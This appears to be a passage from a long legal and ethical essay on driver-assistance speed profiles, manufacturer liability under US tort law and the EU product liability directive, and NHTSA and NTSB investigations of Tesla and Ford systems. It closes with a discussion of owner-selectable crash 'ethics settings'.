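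A driving profile is further from the facts of *Schemel* than the Speed Filter is. The Impala could do 115 mph and Snapchat gave its users a reason to speed, but in both cases a person did the driving. A profile that exceeds the limit does the speeding itself whenever the road allows, after the user selects it with one tap. Causation is also easier to prove, because the car's records can show that the profile was active and what speed it requested. In *Schemel*, one judge agreed with the result partly because nobody had alleged that the driver ever read the advertisements.

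*Schemel* is still a reasonable guide to liability for the accelerator pedal. A driver who presses it to reach 115 mph is using a capability that has other uses, such as escaping danger. A control such as Tesla's Speed Offset is harder to distinguish from the pedal because the driver supplies the number, but the maker still chose how high that number could go and whether the car would apply it beside a school.

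### A jury divides the blame

The most prominent American verdict on driver assistance so far concerns an override. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older Tesla driver assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

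McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that the car was nevertheless defective because it lacked three things:

- a restriction that would have kept drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla (Marquette Law School, 2025). It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The remaining $43 million or so was Tesla's third of about $130 million in total compensation.

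The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict turns makers into insurers of reckless customers. It says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that Florida law judges a design by what was known and feasible when the car was made. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. The Chamber also warns that companies will leave out useful safety technology if including some of it obliges them to include more.

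The point about false alarms deserves weight because Ford gave a similar reason for limiting its system's braking. The point about industry practice is weaker, for the reason Judge Hand gave in the tugboat case. Marketing may also have mattered. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025) describes a 2016 Tesla video that the judge mentioned before trial. The video included the statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and its footage later turned out to have been staged.

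Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek reports that its sponsor can bring it back.

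A reversal in *Benavides* would not necessarily help the maker of a fast profile. Tesla's best argument in that case is that the driver had taken over the car's speed by pressing the accelerator. When a car drives at 60 on a street with a limit of 50 because of its profile, nobody has overridden it, and the safer design may be a slower profile on the same menu.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new product liability rules, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, cover products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older products. Member states must put the new rules into national law by the same date. If a state misses that deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. An injured pedestrian's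 legal position could therefore differ between member states for a while.

Under the directive, software is a product, whether it comes with the car or is installed later as an update. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the directive's preamble refers to the expectations of the public at large. The public includes pedestrians, so it matters less that the owner of a fast car got the behavior described in the settings menu.

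Courts must consider several circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes.

Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. They can't use this defense when the defect comes from software under their control, including updates. Being able to send updates counts as control. A company that sends an update making its Standard profile faster can't argue that the car was safe when it was delivered. It also can't use the defense if it fails to supply an update that the car needs to stay safe.

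The directive may also cover some older cars. Under its preamble, a product that is substantially changed by an update or continued learning counts as newly placed on the market when the change is made. A large enough change in 2027 to how a 2025 car drives could arguably bring the car under the new rules.

A regulator's permission gives the maker little protection, because the directive excuses a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement, and no law requires a maker to offer a fast profile. Breaking a rule affects the maker's liability much more. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes it defective unless the maker proves otherwise. That presumption would probably apply to a car sold with a stored offset above every speed limit, which UN Regulation 171 prohibits.

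### The same crash with two profiles

In the earlier example, a pedestrian is 27.7 meters ahead of a car doing 60 km/h on a 50 km/h street. The car hits the pedestrian, which it would not have done at the speed limit. The car has a driver assistance system, and its user had selected a fast profile that no regulation prohibited the maker from offering. The pedestrian's losses total $1 million.

The speeding makes the user negligent in most American states, and the user, as the driver, can't shift all the blame to the software.

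The claim against the maker then rests mainly on the risk-utility test. The pedestrian proposes a cap at the posted speed limit. The maker answers that the user knew about the slower profiles and rejected them, but whether that defense works depends on the state. Federal permission isn't a complete defense either, because under American law, complying with a vehicle safety standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability for common-law claims such as negligence.

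Suppose the jury assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the user, 30 percent to the maker and 10 percent to the pedestrian, who was looking at a phone. These shares are hypothetical, but the two-to-one split between user and maker is close to what the jury decided in *Benavides*.

Now suppose the user never selected a fast profile but, on several late mornings, pressed the accelerator to reach 60 on a wide road with the same limit. The car learned from these corrections and began driving at 60 by itself on narrower streets. It then hits the same pedestrian in the same way.

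The user is still negligent, because a careful supervisor would have noticed the speed and slowed the car. But the car turned several one-time overrides into a standing preference and applied it on streets where the user had never asked for 60. The maker loses most of its optional-equipment defense, since the user made no informed decision to go without a cap. Even the consumer-expectations test may now help the pedestrian, because an ordinary buyer might not expect overrides on a few hurried mornings to change how the car drives elsewhere.

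A safer design is also easy to identify. In 2019, Hyundai promised software that doesn't learn unsafe habits. A jury might well reverse the two main shares, assigning 30 percent to the user and 60 percent to the maker.

| | Profile the user selected | Profile the car learned |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of user, maker and pedestrian | 60%, 30%, 10% | 30%, 60%, 10% |
| Each pays only its own share, as in Florida | User $600,000, maker $300,000 | User $300,000, maker $600,000 |
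| The same rule, if the user can pay only $50,000 | Pedestrian receives $350,000 | Pedestrian receives $650,000 |
| Either may have to pay for both | Maker pays up to $900,000 and may seek $600,000 from the user | Maker pays up to $900,000 and may seek $300,000 from the user |
| EU directive, if the car is defective | Maker owes about $900,000 | Maker owes about $900,000 |

The last row is the same in both columns because, under the directive, a maker owes an injured person the full award even if someone else contributed to the harm. A court may still reduce the award for the pedestrian's own fault. How the profile came about then matters mainly to the maker and the user, who can argue about it afterward under national law. Where each party pays only its share, that argument also affects how much the pedestrian collects, and the pedestrian can lose more than half the award if the user is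 badly insured.

The learned profile creates a timing problem in American law. New York law defines a defective design by the product's condition when it leaves the seller's hands, and Florida law by its condition at the time of manufacture. At both points, the car has not yet learned anything. The pedestrian's best argument is that the defect was there from the start, because the learning software had no hard limit on the car's speed. European claimants need this argument less, because courts there directly consider what a product learns after sale.

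Liability is also harder to prove when the car learned a profile than when the user selected one. A selected profile leaves a simple record of what the user chose and when. With a learned profile, the pedestrian has to find out which trips the car learned from, what it inferred from them and whether an update changed the result, and the maker holds most of that information. Under the EU directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and it presumes the product defective if the maker fails to do so.

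The maker will argue that the user taught the car to speed. That argument should count for more if the car copied the user than if it went beyond what the user did. If the user had regularly driven at 60 on the street where the crash happened, the learned profile is close to one the user selected, and the user's share should rise toward the level in the first column. If the software went well beyond anything the user approved, as in the earlier lane-change example, the maker's method caused the difference.

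A maker could try to settle liability in advance by having the car show a message such as "You often drive at 60 here. Save this?" Tapping yes is closer to an informed choice, so a jury would probably shift some of the responsibility back to the user, although the car would still be unable to stop within 27.7 meters.

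## US investigations of driver-selected speeding and rolling stops

People usually can't sue over a setting until someone has been harmed, but a safety regulator can act sooner. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once the cars are on the road. A maker whose cars have a safety defect must recall them by telling the owners and fixing the problem for free. Makers often fix software defects with a download.

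### The stop sign recall

In October 2020 Tesla gave a limited group of owners a test version of FSD that could roll through stop signs. Drivers had to enable the function in their profile settings, and it worked only at all-way stops, where traffic from every direction has to stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the other conditions:

- The car was traveling below 5.6 mph.
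- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to remove it from all 53,822 cars that had the test software. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. On its support page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla says it issued the recall "proactively". Consumer Reports points out that the recall came the day after the second meeting, which suggests the agency had at least made its view clear.

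The rolling-stop function's likely consequences were fairly mild. A car moving at 5.6 mph with a reaction time of half a second can stop in less than 2 meters. The driver also gained little. Rolling through saves about 1.7 seconds if the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² and has 15 meters to clear.

NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, explains only that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. Rolling through a stop sign also breaks the law in most states, according to Green Car Reports.

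A stronger reason is that two of the conditions depended on what the software detected. If it missed a cyclist, it would treat the intersection as empty and roll through. A full stop gives the software more time to detect the cyclist and the cyclist more time to react.

Tesla estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, although the function worked only if a driver had enabled it. The defect was therefore offering the option at all. The recall went ahead even though drivers were legally responsible for supervising the car, as FSD drivers are now.

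### Five profiles and no maximum speed

Tesla's 2025 profiles raised the same issue at much higher speeds. Magid tested FSD version 14.1.4, which changed the scroll wheel from adjusting the car's maximum speed to switching between profiles. Only Sloth stayed within the speed limit. Chill went a couple of miles per hour over, and Standard went 5 to 10 over on city streets and freeways. On an open freeway with a 65 mph limit, Hurry went up to 75. Magid did not try Mad Max.

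A driver who wanted to go slower could pick a calmer profile, but could set an exact speed only by turning FSD off and driving manually. Phil Duan, the Tesla engineer who had described most user inputs as errors, wrote "The best part is no part" to explain the removal.

Tesla also encouraged drivers to use its Mad Max mode to go faster. In October 2025 the company reposted a social media post that described the car weaving through traffic and added, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

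Some drivers then reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted limits, and NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information. According to Shepardson's Reuters article, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, the agency also said that the human driver is fully responsible for how the car drives and for obeying traffic laws.

Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla using FSD ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), four of these crashes caused injuries, and other reports concerned lane changes into oncoming traffic. The investigation started as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall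 if the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk.

These figures are not evidence about Mad Max. They count reports that the agency chose to examine and had received before it asked Tesla about the new profile, and they don't show which profile each car was using. The drivers' posts about Mad Max are even weaker evidence, because people tend to post the drives that alarmed or impressed them. Magid's test is more useful in that it rules out a misread sign as the cause of the car's speed in the school zone, where the car's screen showed the correct limit.

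When it opened the wider investigation, NHTSA said that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws." This is compatible with its statement about the driver's responsibility, because a driver can be fined for the same behavior that makes the car defective. But the stop sign recall had already shown that the driver's responsibility doesn't determine which profiles a maker may offer.

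Risk alone does not easily explain why the rolling stop disappeared while the fast profiles stayed. Magid's car passed the school at 30 mph instead of 20, and the extra speed added about 16 times as much kinetic energy as the car would have had in total while rolling through a stop sign at 5.6 mph. One possible explanation is that rolling through a stop sign is always a violation, while a fast profile exceeds the limit only when the road allows it, and many people regard 5 mph over as normal driving. The agency's request for information was also only a first step.

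The driver's responsibility is much clearer when the driver presses the accelerator. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a home and killed a woman inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that, according to federal investigators, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. That was a one-time override, like the one in *Benavides*, and removing the fast profiles would not have prevented the crash.

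### Seventy-two in a work zone

The fullest public investigation of a speed setting concerns Ford's BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but can't order them, examined the two fatal 2024 BlueCruise crashes mentioned earlier.

Drivers could use BlueCruise with either of two speed controls. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, the driver chose a cruising speed, up to 80 mph in hands-free mode, and the car held it unless it had to slow for traffic. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control instead detected the speed limit and adjusted the car's speed when the limit changed. A tolerance setting let the driver go up to 20 mph above or below the limit.

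At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using hands-free BlueCruise in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at about 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

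The 20 mph tolerance was probably not in use. The car didn't record whether the intelligent system was on or what speed limit it had detected, so the NTSB had to infer this from the car's speed. With a limit of 45 mph, the largest tolerance allows 65, but the car was holding 71 to 72. Its records show no pressure on the accelerator in the last 5 seconds, so the driver had probably set the speed through ordinary cruise control, which did not adjust for the speed limit.

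The inference depends on the car's camera having read the signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, and adding 20 makes 75, so a car relying on the map could have been going 72 mph with the intelligent system on. The investigators thought otherwise because the camera's reading overrides the map, and clearly visible 45 mph signs stood at four points in the last mile before the crash.

The board still criticized the tolerance because turning the intelligent system on might not have helped much. At the maximum setting, the Ford could have approached the stopped cars at 65 mph. A rough calculation shows that this setting offers little protection. Another car had swerved around the Elantra shortly before and may have hidden it from the Ford's driver, although investigators couldn't determine for how long. Suppose the Elantra came into view when the Ford was 64 meters away, about 2 seconds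 before the impact, and that an alert driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed on approach | What would allow it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 mph | Ordinary cruise control | Hits the Elantra at about 55 mph |
| 65 mph | Intelligent cruise control with the full 20 mph tolerance | Hits it at about 42 mph |
| 45 mph | Intelligent cruise control with no tolerance | Stops about 15 meters short |

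The speed the driver chose also affected how the car could respond. Because of the 65 mph cutoff, Ford's cruise control would not have slowed for the stationary Elantra at 72 mph even if the sensors had recognized it, but could have done so at 45 mph. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention the cutoff, so even a driver who had read it carefully could have chosen 72 mph without knowing about this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not activate either. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

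The board acknowledged in its report that an adjustable tolerance lets drivers accept responsibility for their own speed. But drivers then have to judge the risk, including the limits of the car's sensors at night, and the board wrote that expecting this of them "is not an effective safety strategy."

### Alcohol, phones and Ford's reply

The driver in Philadelphia was too impaired to judge any of this. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired, and a blood test also found cannabis. The car's driver-facing camera showed her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system still classified her as attentive because it couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of her. She told police she had been going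 no more than 64 mph.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond due to impairment and distraction. It listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

The other crash happened eight days earlier in San Antonio, Texas, when a Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped in the lane. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver, but he had looked at the road for only 1 of the last 5 seconds before the crash. He could have driven at that speed with or without the intelligent system, and the board did not list his speed as a cause.

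Shepardson reports that Ford responded that one of the Mach-E drivers was impaired by alcohol, and said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". The point about alcohol is a fair but limited defense. Someone can drink, pick up a phone and set the cruise control at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone in many ordinary cars, and this driver didn't do so because of a profile menu. Cutting the tolerance from 20 mph to 5 mph would also have changed nothing if the intelligent system was off.

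The defense is weaker against the board's other criticism, that BlueCruise should not have run without the intelligent system. Allowing it to do so left a drunk driver's chosen speed in place for as long as the car kept steering. A sober driver would have been more likely to brake, but a maker can foresee that some of its customers will be drunk or distracted. According to NHTSA figures in the NTSB's report, about 30 percent of American road deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol impairment.

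Hands-free driving also makes supervision harder for sober people. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated tasks while using driver assistance than while driving manually. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent. Even when the law holds drivers responsible, regulators can't tell from that rule how many act as if they are.

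In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford's chief executive, asking the company to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles. It also asked Ford to use "appropriate speed tolerances" that account for traffic, the complexity of the highway and the system's abilities. In a second recommendation, it asked for driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road ahead. The board asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for all makers, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

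The recommendation on speed leaves more room for choice than UN Regulation 171, which bans a stored offset above the limit. The board didn't say what tolerance would be appropriate, so Ford could comply by allowing 10 mph over the limit on an empty motorway and none in a work zone. That would fit the evidence from Philadelphia better than a single tolerance for all roads, but it would be harder for an outsider to check.

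Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated BlueCruise (Shepardson). NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations of its own pending at the time. In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of the system that will handle interchanges and merges under driver supervision (Levin, in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*), which gives the company an opportunity to build in the new limits.

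### School zones without a driver

The Tesla and Ford cases involved drivers who had chosen a setting and were supposed to be watching, but a petition about Tesla's robotaxis involves no such driver. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency received the petition on 23 September 2026 and began evaluating it on 9 October. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis driving under an automated driving system. The petitioner alleges that the vehicles exceed posted limits in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. The agency's summary lists no crashes or injuries.

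When NHTSA opens a petition, it commits only to deciding whether a full investigation is justified. In mid-October it had not decided, and Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment (Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026)). Three videos could show that some cars sped on some days, but not how common speeding is.

Neither account mentions a passenger choosing the speed. A passenger in a Cybercab couldn't brake to correct it either, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. If the allegation is accurate, the speed came from Tesla's software, and NHTSA's answer about Mad Max doesn't apply because there is no human behind the wheel to be responsible.

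A robotaxi doing 30 mph past a school is as dangerous to a child at the curb as Magid's Model 3 was on the Standard profile. The police could have ticketed Magid for a speed that Tesla's software had selected. The case for making users responsible for speed would be stronger if the software kept to the limit until the user chose otherwise, but Standard exceeded the limit without Magid asking for a particular speed.

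The petition is also evidence that taking choices away from users is not enough to protect third parties. A uniform setting protects them only if the maker has set it well. Both federal agencies have investigated Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, because its cars failed to slow or stop properly for school buses, and nobody has blamed passengers' preferences for those failures either.

### Whether faster profiles crash more

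A regulator deciding whether to allow a profile would want to know how often cars using it crash. The investigations can't provide that rate because they start from crashes and complaints, without a count of all the miles people drive in each profile.

Ford customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by the fall of 2026 (Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). By the end of 2025, Ford had filed 35 crash reports with NHTSA under the agency's driver-assistance rules, three of them for fatal crashes. A crash rate calculated from these totals wouldn't separate drivers who used the 20 mph tolerance from those who used none. The crash count may also be incomplete, since Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash only when investigators called a month later.

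Even a complete count for each profile could mislead, because people use different profiles on different roads. Suppose Chill has 1 crash per 10 million miles on motorways and 3 in town, while Hurry has twice as many on each, 2 and 6. If drivers do 90 percent of their Hurry miles on motorways but only 20 percent of their Chill miles there, Hurry's overall rate is 2.4 and Chill's is 2.6. A regulator who compared only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that Hurry was slightly safer.

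## Whether owners may choose whom a car protects in a crash

Two profiles with the same crash rate could still differ greatly in who gets hurt, if one spared its passengers by harming people outside instead. For about a decade, philosophers and lawyers have argued over a proposed control, called an ethics setting, that would let owners tell the car whose life to put first when it can't avoid harming someone. The setting is personal if each owner chooses it and mandatory if the state imposes the same rule on every car. The debate concerns automated driving systems, and none of the menus described so far includes such a control.

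The four questions for sorting settings seem to rule out letting owners choose, because the harm is death and the people outside the car never agreed to it. But the user's own life is also at stake, and the law has often excused people who save themselves.

### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a car with a three-position dial. In egoist mode the car always saves its passengers, and in altruist mode it always saves the people outside. In impartial mode every life counts the same, so the car takes the course that kills fewer people. They apply the dial to three situations in which the car can only stay on course or swerve.

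| The car must kill either | Egoist | Impartial | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | The passer-by dies | The passer-by dies | The passer-by dies |
| One pedestrian or its one passenger | The pedestrian dies | A preset rule or chance decides | The passenger dies |
| Several pedestrians or its one passenger | The pedestrians die | The passenger dies | The passenger dies |

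The dial makes no difference in the first situation because the passenger is in no danger.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a dial that turns continuously. The owner gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and the stranger's life gets the remainder. The car then compares two costs:

cost of a course = weight of the life at risk × probability that the course ends it

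Suppose the owner gives the passenger's safety a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70 percent, the weighted risk of staying on course falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although a car that weighted both people equally would still swerve.

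At a setting of 0.95, the passenger's life counts 19 times as much as the pedestrian's. The car would then take a course certain to kill the pedestrian to avoid a 10 percent risk of killing its passenger. At 0.99, it would do so to avoid a 2 percent risk.

### An excuse arranged in advance

Contissa and colleagues favor the dial mainly for legal reasons. Many criminal codes recognize a "state of necessity", which excuses someone who harms another person to escape a present danger of serious injury, as long as they didn't cause the danger and the harm is proportionate to it. They argue that this could excuse a human driver who keeps going and kills several pedestrians because swerving would kill the driver. A programmer who programmed a car to do the same would have no such excuse, since the programmer is in no danger and is deliberately choosing many deaths over one.

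The dial lets the person whose life is at stake decide, so the defense might apply again. It would protect the passenger only from criminal punishment. The passenger could still owe damages, and the paper predicts that insurers would charge more for an egoist setting.

The necessity defense is weak where it requires a "present" danger, because an owner who turns the dial in the garage faces none at that moment. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes another excuse, the distinction between killing and letting die, because the owner can no longer claim merely to have failed to steer away. The same timing seems to weaken the necessity defense too. They doubt that the defense would cover an owner who avoids a 2 percent risk, and they leave it to regulators and courts to limit how selfish a setting may be.

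Lin (2014) takes a harsher view in *Here's a terrible idea*, writing that an injury resulting from an ethics setting "may be premeditated if it's foreseen". A driver who swerves in panic makes something like a one-time choice, whereas the setting stores a lasting preference about who should die.

Lin also rejects the idea that a dial would free the maker from blame. In his view, it "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer" and leaves the hard question unanswered. The maker may still keep some of that responsibility. Contissa and colleagues agree with Lin that a maker whose dial permits an illegal choice should be liable along with the passenger, and product liability law can treat offering a dangerous setting as a defect in itself.

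### Why every owner might choose self-protection

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave everyone less safe, including the owners who chose to protect themselves. They based this on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if nobody acted selfishly.

In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars, one carrying one person and the other carrying two. A crash is unavoidable, and one of the cars determines which group dies. If both cars minimize deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own passengers, one or two people die, depending on which car decides, for an average of 1.5 deaths.

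The same example can be extended to show the temptation. Take one owner, Johanna, who is equally likely to be any of the three people. Each car is equally likely to be the one that decides, and Johanna's setting applies in whichever car she is riding. Her chance of dying is then:

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimizes deaths | Everyone else protects their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | 33% | 67% |
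| Protect her own car | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the other owners choose, Johanna is safer if her car protects her. Every other owner can reason the same way, so they all end up with a 50 percent risk when it could have been 33 percent. They can't reach the lower risk by promising to minimize total harm, because each of them gains by breaking the promise. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require one rule in every car: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

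The argument assumes, among other things, that Johanna is as likely as anyone else to belong to the larger group. If she always drives alone, the mandatory rule always sacrifices her in this example, so her risk is 100 percent under that rule and 50 percent when everyone is selfish. Gogoll and Müller consider whether their rule would encourage people to share cars, which they think might be no bad thing. But a commuter who has to drive alone has no self-interested reason to accept the rule.

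The bargain also requires everyone involved to have a setting to give up, and pedestrians have none. An owner who agrees to protect pedestrians gets nothing in return unless the owner also walks, so self-interest is a weaker reason to extend the rule to them. A better argument for protecting them is Fletcher's distinction between mutual and one-sided risks, which doesn't depend on a bargain.

Finally, people have to agree on what the rule should minimize. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can stay on course, with a 90 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 percent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimizes expected deaths would stay on course, because the expected toll is 0.9 deaths rather than 1.8. A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls would instead minimize the highest risk that any one person faces, so the car would swerve.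 Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be has a 22.5 percent chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 45 percent chance if it swerves.

### What people say they would buy

Gogoll and Müller also assume that most owners would choose to protect themselves. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys conducted in 2015 with 1,928 participants in the United States.

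In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

The third survey asked people how likely they were to buy cars that made different choices in a crash. In one version, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) later put to language models, the participant is crossing a bridge with a family member when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can kill the pedestrians or plunge into the river, killing both people inside. Although people approved of cars that sacrificed their passengers, the median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected them.

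In the last survey, people were less willing to buy an automated car if regulation required it to minimize deaths. The median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it.

If those answers predicted behavior even roughly, a mandatory setting could cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose automated cars prevent 80 percent of the road deaths in their share of traffic, which would be 59 percent without a mandate. Suppose also that all the remaining deaths in that share come from dilemmas, and that the mandatory setting prevents a third of them, as in the three-person example. The gain would disappear if the share of automated cars fell to about 54.5 percent. If only one in a hundred of the remaining deaths came from a dilemma, a drop of 0.05 percentage points would cancel the gain.

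But the survey answers are poor predictions of what people would buy. Few participants could have ridden in an automated car in 2015, and the survey vividly described the sacrifice just before asking about the purchase. A robotaxi passenger doesn't buy the car and may never ask whom it would protect in a crash.

Later evidence is mixed. The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, collected judgments from more than two million people online and found a strong preference for saving the larger group. This confirms what people approve of, but not what they would choose for themselves. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64 percent said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

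Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl found that people were more generous when the choice involved risk instead of certain death. In their representative German survey, participants used interactive pictures of traffic situations to show how they wanted a car to maneuver. They were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. If owners behave this way, fewer of them would choose the egoist setting than Gogoll and Müller expect. However, participants risked nothing by moving a car on a screen, and a small risk is easier to accept than being driven into a river.

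### Free choice or no setting at all

Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, defend letting users choose whom a car protects. They argue that because engineers can't prevent every crash, a transport system needs a way to protect what people value most, including autonomy, when prevention fails. A user who has chosen the setting keeps some control over a decision that affects their own life, even if the crash turns out badly.

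Their other argument concerns responsibility gaps, which arise when someone could have controlled a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. They imagine a society that reasonably decides not to require lightning rods because storms there are rare. When lightning kills people in a building without one, nobody is to blame, although a rod would have saved them. An automated car that chooses between lives by an unpredictable calculation could create the same kind of gap. With a customizable setting, the maker is responsible for providing it and the user for the choice.

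The responsibility argument supports a mandatory setting just as well, because whoever wrote the rule would then be responsible for it. The autonomy argument does specifically support letting owners choose, but pedestrians also have an interest in decisions that affect their lives. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would let users give more weight to protecting passengers but would ban settings that discriminate by race or gender, because they think the duty to protect others from harm outweighs respect for the user's autonomy. That reason seems to rule out the egoist setting too. Their case is more convincing for the gentler choices they mention, such as slowing down to let another car merge or stopping for an animal.

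Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that owners who choose a setting that sacrifices others to save themselves treat those people merely as means, and that a state that imposes a mandatory setting does the same. He adds that even people who care only about consequences should worry about mandatory settings, which he compares to John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill, and the organs save two or more patients. More people would survive, but everyone would live in fear. Bracanović concludes that cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives, but says that fewer people would die with no setting than with personal settings.

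The lottery takes someone who was in no danger, so the comparison fits a bystander on the pavement better than people who are already in the car's path. His claim about deaths is also doubtful. In the three-person example, a car that hits whichever group is in the way kills 1.5 people on average, as many as the selfish cars do. A car without an ethics setting still has to respond to an imminent crash. If it always brakes in its lane, it protects people outside that lane and, in many cases, its own passengers.

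### Germany's rules

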